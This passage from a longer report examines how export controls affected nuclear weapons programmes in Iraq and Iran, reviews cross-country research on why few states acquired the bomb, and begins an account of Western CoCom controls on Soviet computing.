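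Sellers outside the system also threaten export controls. Braun and Chyba warned that developing countries with weapons programmes would trade with one another, each supplying what the others lacked, until export controls no longer mattered. North Korea comes closest to this. It can now make its own centrifuges, it belongs to no suppliers' group, and it is believed to have supplied the reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. Kemp names North Korea and Iran as the most likely sellers of a complete centrifuge plant, which would spare the buyer most of the years that Khan's customers spent trying to make his designs work.

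## Iraq and Iran: controls on ordinary industrial goods

Iraq turned down Khan's network, but it spent the 1980s buying machine tools, electronics and metals from ordinary Western manufacturers for a secret bomb programme. Few governments tried hard to stop the sales. After the programme came to light in 1991, exporting states agreed on a list of such goods to control, and Iran later became one of the main targets of those controls. Iraq never finished a bomb, and as far as outsiders know Iran had not built one by December 2026. Export controls are only one possible reason. Iraq also ran its programme badly and then lost a war, while Iran has faced sabotage, sanctions and bombing, and has twice limited its own work.

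### An old method from open sources

In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that the attack led them to start enriching uranium in secret. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the programme, recommended electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. The Manhattan Project had used this method, but the United States stopped using it for uranium soon after the war. exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement* gives three reasons Iraq revived it: the method was largely unclassified, Iraqi industry could hope to make the equipment, and the main items were not on any nuclear control list.

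Two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that Iraqi engineers started from declassified American data and improved on it with modern electronics. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes how Iraqi intelligence also used networks of students in the United States to reach university libraries. Open sources were not enough, however. Iraq ran into severe technical problems and looked for the parts of the American work that were still secret.

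Western intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts had overlooked the possibility that a country would use electromagnetic separation. Some experts found it hard to believe even after inspectors began uncovering the plant.

Iraq considered enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion more than once and, by its own account, rejected the method partly because the purchases would have attracted attention. This is some of the most direct evidence that controls influenced the programme. But Iraq might well have failed at diffusion anyway, so nobody can say how much time it lost by rejecting it.

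### What Western firms sold

Iraq could buy almost everything except a complete enrichment plant. European foundries cast large pieces of iron for the magnets in a rough form that did not reveal their purpose, and Iraqi workshops finished them. A Finnish firm supplied hundreds of tonnes of specialised copper conductor and apparently never asked what it was for. A Yugoslav state company put up the buildings of the main plant, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, under a contract worth more than $100 million. It believed Iraq would make heavy military equipment there.

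Iraq made some items at home to avoid attention. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 special power supplies, and large orders might have alarmed the sellers' governments, so Iraq bought about 40 from seven firms and copied some of them. Most of the parts for the copies still came from abroad, and Jaffar suggested that Iraq would have struggled to build the units from scratch.

Iraq's work on gas centrifuges, which began in earnest in 1987, depended even more on foreigners. In its own account, reported in Fox News' *Iraq Used Many Suppliers for Nuke Program*, Iraq gave most of the credit to German experts and companies, one of which sold it old centrifuge designs. Davis and Kay found large amounts of special steel and carbon fibre whose export the supplier countries already controlled. Some of the machines had fittings made for centrifuge work. UN inspectors concluded that a few manufacturers might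 not have known who the final customer was, but that the middlemen certainly did.

Some governments approved sales that should have made them suspicious. Early in 1988 the US Commerce Department licensed $1.4 million of machine tools and lasers for Iraq, although the application mentioned repairs to "jet engines, rocket cases, etc." The Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks weapons-related exports, argued that the department could have blocked such sales under existing rules. In 1987 Britain approved exports by the toolmaker Matrix Churchill for civilian use. The tools went to arms factories, and by 1989 the firm was making centrifuge components for Iraq in its own workshops, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Davis and Kay suggest that the American tilt towards Iraq in its war with Iran made things easier for the Iraqis.

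### How close Iraq came

Inspectors entered Iraq in May 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. Davis and Kay estimated that the nuclear programme had cost $5–10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Yet Tarmiya had produced only about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4 per cent. The IAEA (2003) found no sign that Iraq had ever made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material.

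Estimates of how long Iraq still needed to build a bomb vary by several years. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that knowledgeable people had expected an Iraqi nuclear test before the end of 1991 without the war. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who wrote *Unclear Physics*, a history of the programme, thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s.

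A date in the mid-1990s best fits the state of the plant. Tarmiya's main hall had room for 70 separators. Iraq had installed about one a month since January 1990, and when the war began a year later, eight were running, well below their intended performance. At that pace the hall would have been full in early 1996. Workers were assembling 17 more, so the pace would probably have risen, but Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have got all 70 to work as designed. The IAEA also judged that Iraq still had "significant hurdles to overcome" in building the weapon itself.

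Iraq tried two shortcuts. Around the end of 1989 it asked Brazil for about five tonnes of partly enriched uranium without safeguards, which would have more than tripled Tarmiya's yearly output. Brazil, which did not yet belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, declined. Its government was trying to improve the country's reputation abroad. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its research reactor fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards. The war ended that effort within months.

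### Scarcity or mismanagement?

Braut-Hegghammer blames the regime for most of the delay in Iraq's nuclear programme. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she argues that dictators who concentrate power in their own hands weaken the institutions that a complicated technical project needs. Saddam Hussein knew nothing about nuclear science, and his scientists told him only what suited them. In 1985 they promised him a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, and they spent days in meetings blaming one another. They then blamed an agency run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, and Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of them.

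Kamil ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment in Germany and elsewhere, and the programme began to make progress. Iraq had been importing ordinary goods since 1982, so the rule can't have covered those, but it probably kept out foreign experts and designs. If so, Saddam had for years denied his own programme much of what an effective export control would have blocked.

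Libya could also buy a great deal, but its scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s and achieved nothing. Many did not turn up for work, and staff left expensive equipment in its boxes because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would break it. Iraq had better institutions than Libya and got much further, which supports Braut-Hegghammer's view that how much a country gains from what it buys depends on management.

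Her argument is compatible with controls having had some effect in Iraq. Because exporting states were reluctant to sell enrichment plants, Iraq had to take on the kind of project its managers handled worst, with hundreds of parts to design, order, copy and fit together. Bad management therefore made the controls more effective. The American study could be right that Iraq might have had a bomb before 1990 without controls, but only if a supplier had been willing to sell it a working plant and teach Iraqis to run it.

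After 1991, Iraq's nuclear programme faced a UN ban on most trade and inspectors who were dismantling it. The inspectors had removed all weapons-usable material by February 1994. Inspectors who later returned to Iraq reported in the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that its industry had deteriorated substantially, and that less than a third of the centrifuge staff still worked at the company that had taken over from their group. They found no evidence of a revived programme. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, contrasts the four years without inspectors from 1998 with the rapid progress of 1987 to 1990, and points out that sanctions were in force only in the later period. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, credited both sanctions and inspections, but gave inspections more of the credit. An embargo on most of a country's trade restricts far more than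 a list of controlled goods, so this success is weak evidence of what a list could have done alone.

Watching purchases can also mislead. Before the US invasion in 2003, Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes raised fears that it was building centrifuges again. The IAEA investigated and found no evidence that Iraq wanted them for anything but rockets.

### The dual-use list of 1992

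The Nuclear Suppliers Group had controlled specialised nuclear equipment since the 1970s, but Iraq got around its rules. The group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that much of Iraq's secret programme consisted of buying unlisted dual-use goods and using them to build listed ones. Suppliers had known for some time that buyers did this. Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, writes that they were already moving towards tighter rules in late 1990, but that the Gulf War revealed how large the gap in the controls was. Strulak, who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, mainly blames commercial interests for its failure to act earlier.

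After a year of negotiation, 27 governments adopted a list of some 65 items, including equipment, materials and technology, at a meeting in Warsaw in April 1992. It took effect in January 1993. Under the rules that accompany the list, a government should refuse a sale if:

- the buyer would use the item in a nuclear explosive or in nuclear facilities without safeguards;
- there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert it to such a use;
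- the sale would otherwise work against the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

Most buyers want the listed goods for ordinary industry, and the governments did not ban them. Each government still decides for itself whether a risk is unacceptable.

The list would have made Tarmiya harder to equip if it covered the right items. It would have helped less with Iraq's centrifuges, because Iraq had bought materials for those despite existing controls. Preventing such purchases required better enforcement and governments willing to lose a sale. Supply from outside the group has also become a greater weakness since then. Hibbs (2013), in *Strengthening Legitimacy and Political Will for Nuclear Trade Controls*, estimated that perhaps 150 countries make goods that could count as dual-use nuclear items, about three times the group's membership.

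### Iran loses its suppliers

In the 1980s the United States began pressing other countries not to sell nuclear technology to Iran. A West German company had started building two power reactors at Bushehr in 1975 but stopped after the 1979 revolution, and West Germany later refused to let it finish them. In the early 1990s India gave up a plan to sell Iran a research reactor, and Argentina stopped a sale of equipment for making fuel. Russia took over Bushehr in 1995 but dropped a plan to supply a centrifuge plant after American objections. In 1997 China agreed to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, including work on a plant at Isfahan that would prepare uranium for enrichment.

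These refusals had very different effects. Bushehr did not supply electricity until 2011, more than three decades after work began, though revolution, war and slow Russian construction also contributed to the delay. At Isfahan, Iran kept the Chinese designs, built the plant itself and had it running by the mid-2000s. Losing the Russian centrifuge plant probably mattered most, because it left Iran with the designs and parts it had bought from Khan's network.

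Iran made its first purchase from the network in 1987. When inspectors visited Natanz, its main enrichment site, in February 2003, they found about 160 centrifuges at a pilot plant. Iran then suspended most of its enrichment work under European pressure and resumed it in early 2006. It completed its first set of connected machines that year, 19 years after the first purchase. The suspension accounts for roughly two of those years, and the other 17 are harder to explain. Montgomery stresses the poor centrifuge design, a flaw Iran itself recognised, and Iran's slow progress in making parts at home. The war with Iraq, secrecy and a shortage of money must have contributed too.

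### Shortages and sabotage

In December 2006 the UN Security Council required all states to block sales to Iran of goods that could help it enrich uranium, and in June 2010 it tightened the rules. The UN's panel of experts reported in 2012 that the sanctions were slowing Iran's purchases of some critical items, although enrichment continued. Analysts, including the former inspector David Albright, thought Iran was short of the special steel and carbon fibre it needed for better centrifuges.

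The dates partly support this. Montgomery notes that Iran could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. By late 2013 it had installed about 1,000 advanced machines at Natanz, compared with about 18,000 of the old type. A shortage of materials would explain the slow start, but so would ordinary trouble with a new machine. The UN panel also saw fewer attempted purchases after mid-2013. Controls may have been deterring Iran, or Iran may have been hiding its orders better, making more at home, or behaving cautiously during nuclear talks.

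Stuxnet, a computer virus widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz during the same period, and Iran removed about 1,000 of them around the end of 2009. The plant still produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Montgomery points out that sabotage and export controls both do more harm when a country struggles to make its own parts.

This makes it hard to say how much each measure contributed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose sabotage destroys 1,000 centrifuges. A country that makes 200 a month replaces them in 5 months. If a shortage of steel limits it to 50 a month, replacing them takes 20 months. The extra 15 months require both the attack and the shortage, so they can't be attributed to either alone. Bad management complicates the accounting in the same way, because a badly run factory takes longer to recover from either.

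### The 2015 agreement and its collapse

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad. The American government estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The agreement also gave Iran a legal route for buying dual-use goods, with the UN Security Council's approval. Iran's enrichment programme shrank most when the country had the best legal access to foreign equipment, because its government had agreed to the limits.

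President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, a level that needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The table gives approximate figures from the IAEA's reports and the text of the agreement.

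| Date | Centrifuges installed | Enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | 8,700, fewer than half in use | 1.2 tonnes, all low-enriched |
| November 2013 | 19,000 | 5 tonnes, some of it at 20 per cent |
| January 2016 | 6,100 allowed | 0.2 tonnes allowed, at up to 3.67 per cent |
| June 2025 | 20,000, more than half of them advanced | 9.9 tonnes, including 441 kg at up to 60 per cent |

By June 2025 controls on special materials had failed to prevent Iran from making advanced centrifuges in large numbers. The controls may still have reduced the number or quality of the machines, but outsiders can't check because in 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to data on its centrifuge workshops. American sanctions on Iran's oil and banks were far broader than any control list, yet Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew fastest while those sanctions were in force.

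Iran's lack of a bomb is a poor measure of how much export controls delayed its nuclear program. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had stopped its work on weapon design in late 2003, and in early 2025 they still judged that it was not building a weapon. If they were right, Iran spent more than twenty years building up its ability to make bomb material without deciding to build a bomb. Threats, diplomacy and the cost of sanctions may all have influenced Iran's leaders, as may their own view of what a bomb would bring them.

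Researchers also disagree about how well Iran ran its programme. Braut-Hegghammer calls Iran a strong state, much more likely to get nuclear weapons than Saudi Arabia, while Montgomery thinks its programme was not an example of good governance. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, bad management explains little of the slow progress before 2006, and more of it must be due to the poor design, controls or Iran's own caution.

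### After the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that, as officials understood it in November 2026, the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan. Iran declared that plant to the IAEA on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material. Diplomats believe it lies in a tunnel complex that was among the targets.

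Iran has not allowed inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in that campaign. Attacks hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The figure of 440.9 kilograms for the most highly enriched uranium dates from the day the first strikes began. By the IAEA's usual yardstick, that much uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In a report of 1 September 2026, the agency said it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*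 (2026)).

The bombing put Iran's known enrichment plants out of action within days, which decades of controls had not done. It is not known how long the plants will stay out of action. Bombing does not remove the skills that Iran's engineers have built up since 1987, and most of the work of enriching the missing uranium is already done. The UN's restrictions on sales to Iran came back into force in September 2025, although Russia and China reject them. The restrictions could slow the rebuilding of a large plant, which would need thousands of new machines. They would matter much less if Iran has enough centrifuges or parts in storage for a small plant. Inspectors have not been able to count those for more than five years.

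## Why only nine states have the bomb: the evidence across countries

Iran's history alone can't show how much export controls matter, because war, sabotage and politics affected its programme at the same time. Political scientists have therefore compared many countries. Some explain the small number of nuclear states by supply (the bomb was hard to get), and others by demand (few governments wanted one badly enough). Only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons, so there are very few cases for testing either explanation.

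### Forecasts that failed

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might soon have the bomb. He drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. According to Carl Robichaud in the magazine *Asterisk* (2023), McNamara expected that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow, because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of what it had been. By the end of 1973 only China and Israel had the bomb. India and South Africa got it later, and the other four never did.

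Most experts of the time were just as pessimistic. Moeed Yusuf surveyed forecasts made between 1949 and 1964 and found that an overwhelming majority treated the spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to build a bomb once it was physically able to. A year after India's 1974 test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow, but only three have acquired nuclear weapons since then.

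Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, divides the record into three periods.

| Period | Countries that acquired the bomb | New nuclear states per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India | 2.3 |
| 1975–90 | South Africa, Pakistan | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | North Korea | 0.4 |

South Africa gave up its bombs at about the time the last period began, so the total has stayed at nine.

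The slowdown is less certain than it looks in the table. If each of the ten acquisitions had been equally likely to happen in any year from 1945 to 2014, there would still have been about an 8 per cent chance of seven or more falling in the first 30 years. Gheorghe dates India's bomb to 1974, but some researchers do not count India as a nuclear weapon state that early. If India is moved to a later period, six acquisitions fall in the first 30 years, and the chance of six or more is 22 per cent.

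The number of countries trying has fallen too. Gheorghe counts twelve in 1975–80 that were seeking a bomb, or were seeking or already had the means to make one at short notice. By 2014 she found only one country still seeking either, Saudi Arabia. (Iran presumably counts as already having the means.)

### Competition among sellers

Gheorghe argues that the bomb spreads when sellers compete. A buyer with several possible suppliers can play them off against one another to get lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions. Great powers want to prevent this, and their best method is a cartel whose members all refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. In her account, a cartel is easiest to organise when one power dominates the world, harder when there are two, and hardest when there are several. Bitter rivalry also makes it harder. She therefore expects the bomb to have spread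 quickly in the early Cold War, slowly once the superpowers began to cooperate, and hardly at all under American dominance.

To test this, she identified who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She plotted the numbers of suppliers, sales and nuclear states over time, and added case studies of India, South Korea and Romania. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after the suppliers' group formed in 1975, and the few later ones came with strict safeguards. The timing fits her theory, but comparing trends can't show how many bombs the cartel prevented.

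India is an example of this bargaining. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, visited Moscow while the United States was arranging to build a research reactor near Bombay. Gheorghe recounts that Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny that they had reached a deal with Moscow, and later told the Americans how generous the Soviet Union could be. They also used talks with France to attract the British, one of whom complained of "running a bad third". Britain supplied the design of India's first research reactor that year, on better terms than France had offered. India also refused international safeguards on its imports and made separate arrangements with each seller.

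The bookseller Woodslane's description of Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, adds that more than thirty states have sought the bomb. It contrasts China, India and Israel, which exploited the early competition, with latecomers such as Brazil and Iraq, which met a united front. Israel fits this account well, since France supplied the reactor and the plutonium plant at Dimona, and Israel secretly built its first bomb in 1967. Brazil and Iraq fit less well, because West Germany refused to give up its nuclear deal with Brazil, and Iraq could buy nearly everything except a complete enrichment plant.

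Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, accepts that the distribution of power matters but offers two simpler explanations for the same trends. The first is that treaties, export rules and norms against the bomb grew stronger over the same decades. The second is that suppliers learned from India's test how dangerous their exports could be, and may never be so generous again. If that is right, suppliers could stay careful even when the great powers are at odds.

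Gheorghe expects the opposite, because she thinks American dominance began giving way to a world of several competing powers around 2014. Early wrote that a sharp rise in sensitive sales and new nuclear states over the next 10 to 20 years would support her theory. No new country had acquired nuclear weapons by December 2026. This is only slight evidence against her theory, since a weapons programme that began in 2014 could easily still be unfinished.

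### Which kinds of help matter

Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) summarises the main statistical studies of whether countries that receive nuclear help are more likely to build bombs. Matthew Kroenig compiled data on sensitive assistance, the help that bears most directly on making a bomb, and found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Such help lets a country skip stages of design and learn from people who have done the work. At an event described in Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010), Kroenig argued that governments are especially worrying as suppliers because they have the resources and expertise to undermine export controls.

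Matthew Fuhrmann looked at civilian help instead and found that countries with more agreements for peaceful nuclear cooperation were more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. This finding would be a stronger argument for restricting exports, because it covers ordinary reactors and training as well as plants that make fissile material.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in either study. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to look for foreign help, so foreign help and the pursuit of a bomb would go together even if the help achieved little. Iran and Libya, for example, sought Khan's help because they already wanted enrichment, and then made slow progress with it.

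Miller compared countries that had nuclear power programmes, or were building power reactors, with other countries. Those with programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries that sought them, those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. He accepts that reactors add to a country's technical ability, but argues that they also attract attention from foreign intelligence services and give other governments something to withhold. South Korea, for example, gave up its French plutonium plant when American credits for a power reactor were at stake.

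Gibbons (*Supply to Deny*, 2019) adds that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that recent research has underrated this benefit. Neither her findings nor Miller's contradict Kroenig's, because a power reactor is much less useful for making a bomb than an enrichment plant. Their findings are harder to reconcile with Fuhrmann's, although he counted many kinds of agreement and Miller only power programmes. The case for withholding enrichment and reprocessing plants is therefore much stronger than for withholding reactors.

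### Why later programmes took longer

In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) compared countries that tried to build the bomb in different decades. All seven that launched a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that have launched one since 1970, only three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Hymans counted six of the others as failures and Iran as undecided. Projects slowed even though the technology was becoming easier to find throughout this time.

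A gap this large in success rates is unlikely to be due to luck. If the date made no difference, all seven unsuccessful programmes, including Iran's, would fall in the later group by chance only about one time in 160. But the result depends on what counts as a dedicated project. Sweden, Canada and Australia considered or pursued the bomb early, and Hymans counts none of them as failures. Yet he says five of the six later failures had not made much progress either. If those three early countries also counted as failures, the chance would rise to about one in 11.

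Hymans mainly blames management. Early nuclear projects, even Stalin's, left scientists a good deal of professional freedom, while most later ones relied on fear and reward. In 1987, he writes, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The scientist thought it would take two years but said one out of fear. Kamil gave him 45 days, and in the rush the rotor cracked on its first test.

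Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer both blame Iraqi management, but they disagree about whether Kamil, its most notorious manager, helped or hurt the programme. According to the Carnegie Endowment's review of his book, Hymans argues that Kamil stifled a project that was slowly making progress. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq began to make progress after Kamil took over. Such disagreement makes it hard to rate management in 17 programmes without being swayed by how each one ended, and Hymans admits that the quality of institutions is difficult to measure.

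Hymans thinks export controls mattered less. He accepts that the treaty system closed the most straightforward routes to a bomb, but he points out that it became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. This is a strong argument against giving the 1992 list of dual-use goods much credit for the slowdown. It is a weaker argument against crediting the refusal to sell complete enrichment and reprocessing plants, because most suppliers had adopted that policy by the late 1970s.

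A slower programme also gives a government more time to change its mind. Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) examines such secondary effects of supply-side controls. Her book *Nuclear Decisions* (2023) follows nine states through three periods in which outside conditions either constrained their programmes or freed them. It describes leaders who repeatedly decide whether to speed up or turn back, and rejects the idea that a determined state heads straight for the bomb.

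If she is right, delay makes failure more likely. Suppose a government has a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of abandoning its programme each year. A programme that needs 7 years would be completed 70 per cent of the time, and one that needs 17 years 42 per cent of the time. Hymans himself argues that leaders lose interest when a programme goes badly. A control that only slows a programme could therefore help to end it, but so could bad management.

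### The costs of refusing

Refusing to sell can also make a country harder to stop later. Daniel Salisbury examines this risk in a chapter of *Atomic Backfires*, edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics. As Stephen Herzog summarises the argument in the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?*, controls can lead a country to make the technology itself, get better at smuggling and turn to suppliers who ask fewer questions. They may also push potential partners of the United States towards Russia and China.

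In New Frontiers' *Nuclear Threats* (2026), Herzog adds that once a country makes everything at home, foreign governments find it harder to see what it is doing, as they did with the Soviet centrifuge plants. But making everything at home also takes time, and a country with weak industry may never manage it. Controls may therefore make a programme both slower and harder to detect, and the delay is worth less if other governments do not know they need to use it.

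Herzog thinks controls can do a lot, and he does not conclude that governments should drop them. He wants governments to pay more attention to the fears that make a country want a bomb.

### Countries that could have built one

Robichaud thinks most countries weighed the costs and benefits and decided against nuclear weapons, and the record of the countries on McNamara's list supports him. Sweden, Australia and Japan all ran centrifuge programmes, and West Germany was a partner in Urenco. Export controls could hardly have kept these four countries from getting the bomb for long. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, finds that only a handful of countries have ever had the technology to make fissile material, and that most of those have put off building a weapon or decided against it.

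Protection by a nuclear power is one likely reason so few states have the bomb. After India's test the United States repeated its promises to defend allies that did without the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in Eastern Europe. Such promises do not always work. France built its bomb while it was an American ally, and Britain continued its own programme after NATO was founded. In another chapter of *Atomic Backfires*, Gheorghe argues that allies compare the protection they get, and that this jealousy influenced both countries.

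The protection may also be weakening. Anderson and Bell (2023) argue that American policy helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but that it is becoming less effective because of a less favourable balance of power, divisions at home and declining legitimacy abroad. Politicians in Poland and South Korea have talked openly of acquiring nuclear weapons. Dalton (2026) examines what would follow if the United States accepted friendly countries having their own bombs, and calls it "wishful thinking" to expect the weapons to solve those countries' security problems.

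The Non-Proliferation Treaty is another possible cause. Its membership grew from 46 to 91 by 1975 and is now almost universal. Every country in Latin America and the Caribbean has also joined a regional treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Robichaud thinks the norm behind these treaties may matter more than guarantees, export rules or sanctions, because most governments no longer see the bomb as useful to own.

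However, a country that does not want the bomb gives up nothing by signing, so members would seek it less often even if the treaty had no effect. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, by estimating how willing each country was to join treaties in general. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of members with non-members, though a country's willingness to join treaties may be a poor measure of how much it wants the bomb. Iraq and Libya, for example, ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were members.

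Economic pressure is the most disputed cause. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has worked since the late 1970s, mostly by deterring governments with a lot to lose from starting a programme. The United States therefore imposes sanctions mainly on governments that have already decided to accept them. For example, if 20 governments consider building a bomb and the threat deters 15, the other five go ahead. If sanctions then persuade one of those five to stop, the success rate of imposed sanctions is one in five, although the policy stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

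The numbers in that example are invented, and the deterred governments are hard to identify in practice. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) is less favourable to coercion. It finds that some of the best-known coercive policies carried the greatest risk of making matters worse, while offers of lasting cooperation had the best prospects. Her data, described in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation* (2018), combine 14 existing datasets into more than 8,000 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1945 and 2012. Selection affects this result too, because governments tend to threaten the hardest cases and offer cooperation to friendlier ones. She reports that the findings hold after allowing for other known influences, but these are unlikely to include everything that made a case hard.

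South Africa shows that a fall in demand can lead a country to disarm. It built six bombs in secret despite suppliers' efforts to stop it, then became the only country to give up nuclear weapons it had made itself. Robichaud dates the dismantling to 1989, probably the year of the decision, and Scheinman (2021) dates it to 1991, probably the year it was completed. By then South Africa's war in Angola was winding down and white rule was ending, but nobody had cut off anything the existing bombs needed.

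### Separating supply from demand

Almost every proposed cause changed within a few years of 1974. Suppliers agreed on common rules, treaty membership doubled, the superpowers began to cooperate, and Congress tied American nuclear exports to full-scope safeguards. Hymans points out that, at about the same time, more of the countries seeking the bomb were poorer ones with weaker institutions. Each of these changes would lead to fewer nuclear states, so we cannot tell from a fall in proliferation after 1974 which of them mattered most.

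More data of the same kind would not help much. Petrovics uses over 8,000 observations, but only ten countries have ever acquired the bomb. Statisticians often want about ten events for every cause in a model, so ten cases are enough to study only one cause of acquisition, and there are at least six plausible ones. Studies of which countries start programmes have more cases, but researchers disagree about what counts as starting. Small changes in coding, such as the date assigned to India's bomb, can alter the result.

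The supply and demand explanations conflict less when they are applied to different countries. Limited supply can't explain why Japan and Sweden have no bomb, since both could have built one. Iraq and Libya spent years trying and failed, which weak demand can't explain. The dispute over those two countries is whether export controls or bad management caused the failure.

The counts also give a rough upper limit on how many states export controls could have directly stopped from getting the bomb. If more than thirty states have sought it and ten got it, more than twenty did not. Hymans lists only seven unsuccessful dedicated projects, including Iran's. The two counts use different definitions, but most of those states probably stopped before they had a serious programme to obstruct. Controls may have helped to discourage some of them by making the bomb look slow and expensive, but that effect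 would have come through a government's decision, which security guarantees, treaties and threats of sanctions were also influencing.

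## Western controls on Soviet computing

Nuclear export controls were meant to keep many countries from reaching a fixed goal, a nuclear weapon. From 1949, Western governments also used export controls to try to keep the Soviet Union behind in technologies that kept improving, and computing became one of the most important. The Soviet Union got computers and chips like those of the West, but usually several years later. Writers disagree about how much of that lag the controls caused.

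### How CoCom worked

CoCom began coordinating its members' controls from Paris in January 1950. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) lists 15 members in the mid-1980s: the United States, Canada, Japan, Turkey and eleven countries in western Europe. They signed no treaty. They kept three secret lists, covering nuclear goods, arms, and dual-use goods, which included computers.

Any member could veto additions to the lists and exceptions for particular sales. Governments could approve sales of items in the less sensitive half of the dual-use list themselves. Each government decided whether to bring a sale to the committee, which could not punish a member that broke the rules. The committee's permanent staff of about a dozen had no computer before 1976.

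The rules could penalise a country for following them. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-shaping presses. The US government refused because the presses might help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed its mind because France could supply them. French firms had already exported such presses without asking CoCom, but France would not admit this, so CoCom rejected the American request.

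The United States generally wanted longer lists of controlled goods than its allies, and it had less trade to lose. Sales to the East made up 1.7 per cent of American exports, while trade with the East was 2 to 6 per cent of the total for the larger European countries. The United States required licences for 625 categories of goods, about 70 per cent of which were not on CoCom's list. It also required foreign firms to get its permission before reselling some American goods. Allies thought this infringed their sovereignty, and suspected that American officials handled their requests slowly to help American firms.

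### From Soviet designs to IBM's

Soviet engineers designed their own early computers. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had one running by 1951. His BESM-6 of the late 1960s performed about a million operations a second, a speed that an American machine had passed in 1964. Soviet institutes built many models that could not run one another's programs.

IBM had dealt with the same problem in the West with its System/360, a range of computers launched in 1964 that all ran the same software. The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) says this made the System/360 all too tempting to copy. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) dates the final decision to follow IBM to 1969, when five East European countries joined a Soviet project called Ryad. The choice gave them a proven design and a large stock of software. They hoped to have 35,000 Ryad computers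 running by 1980.

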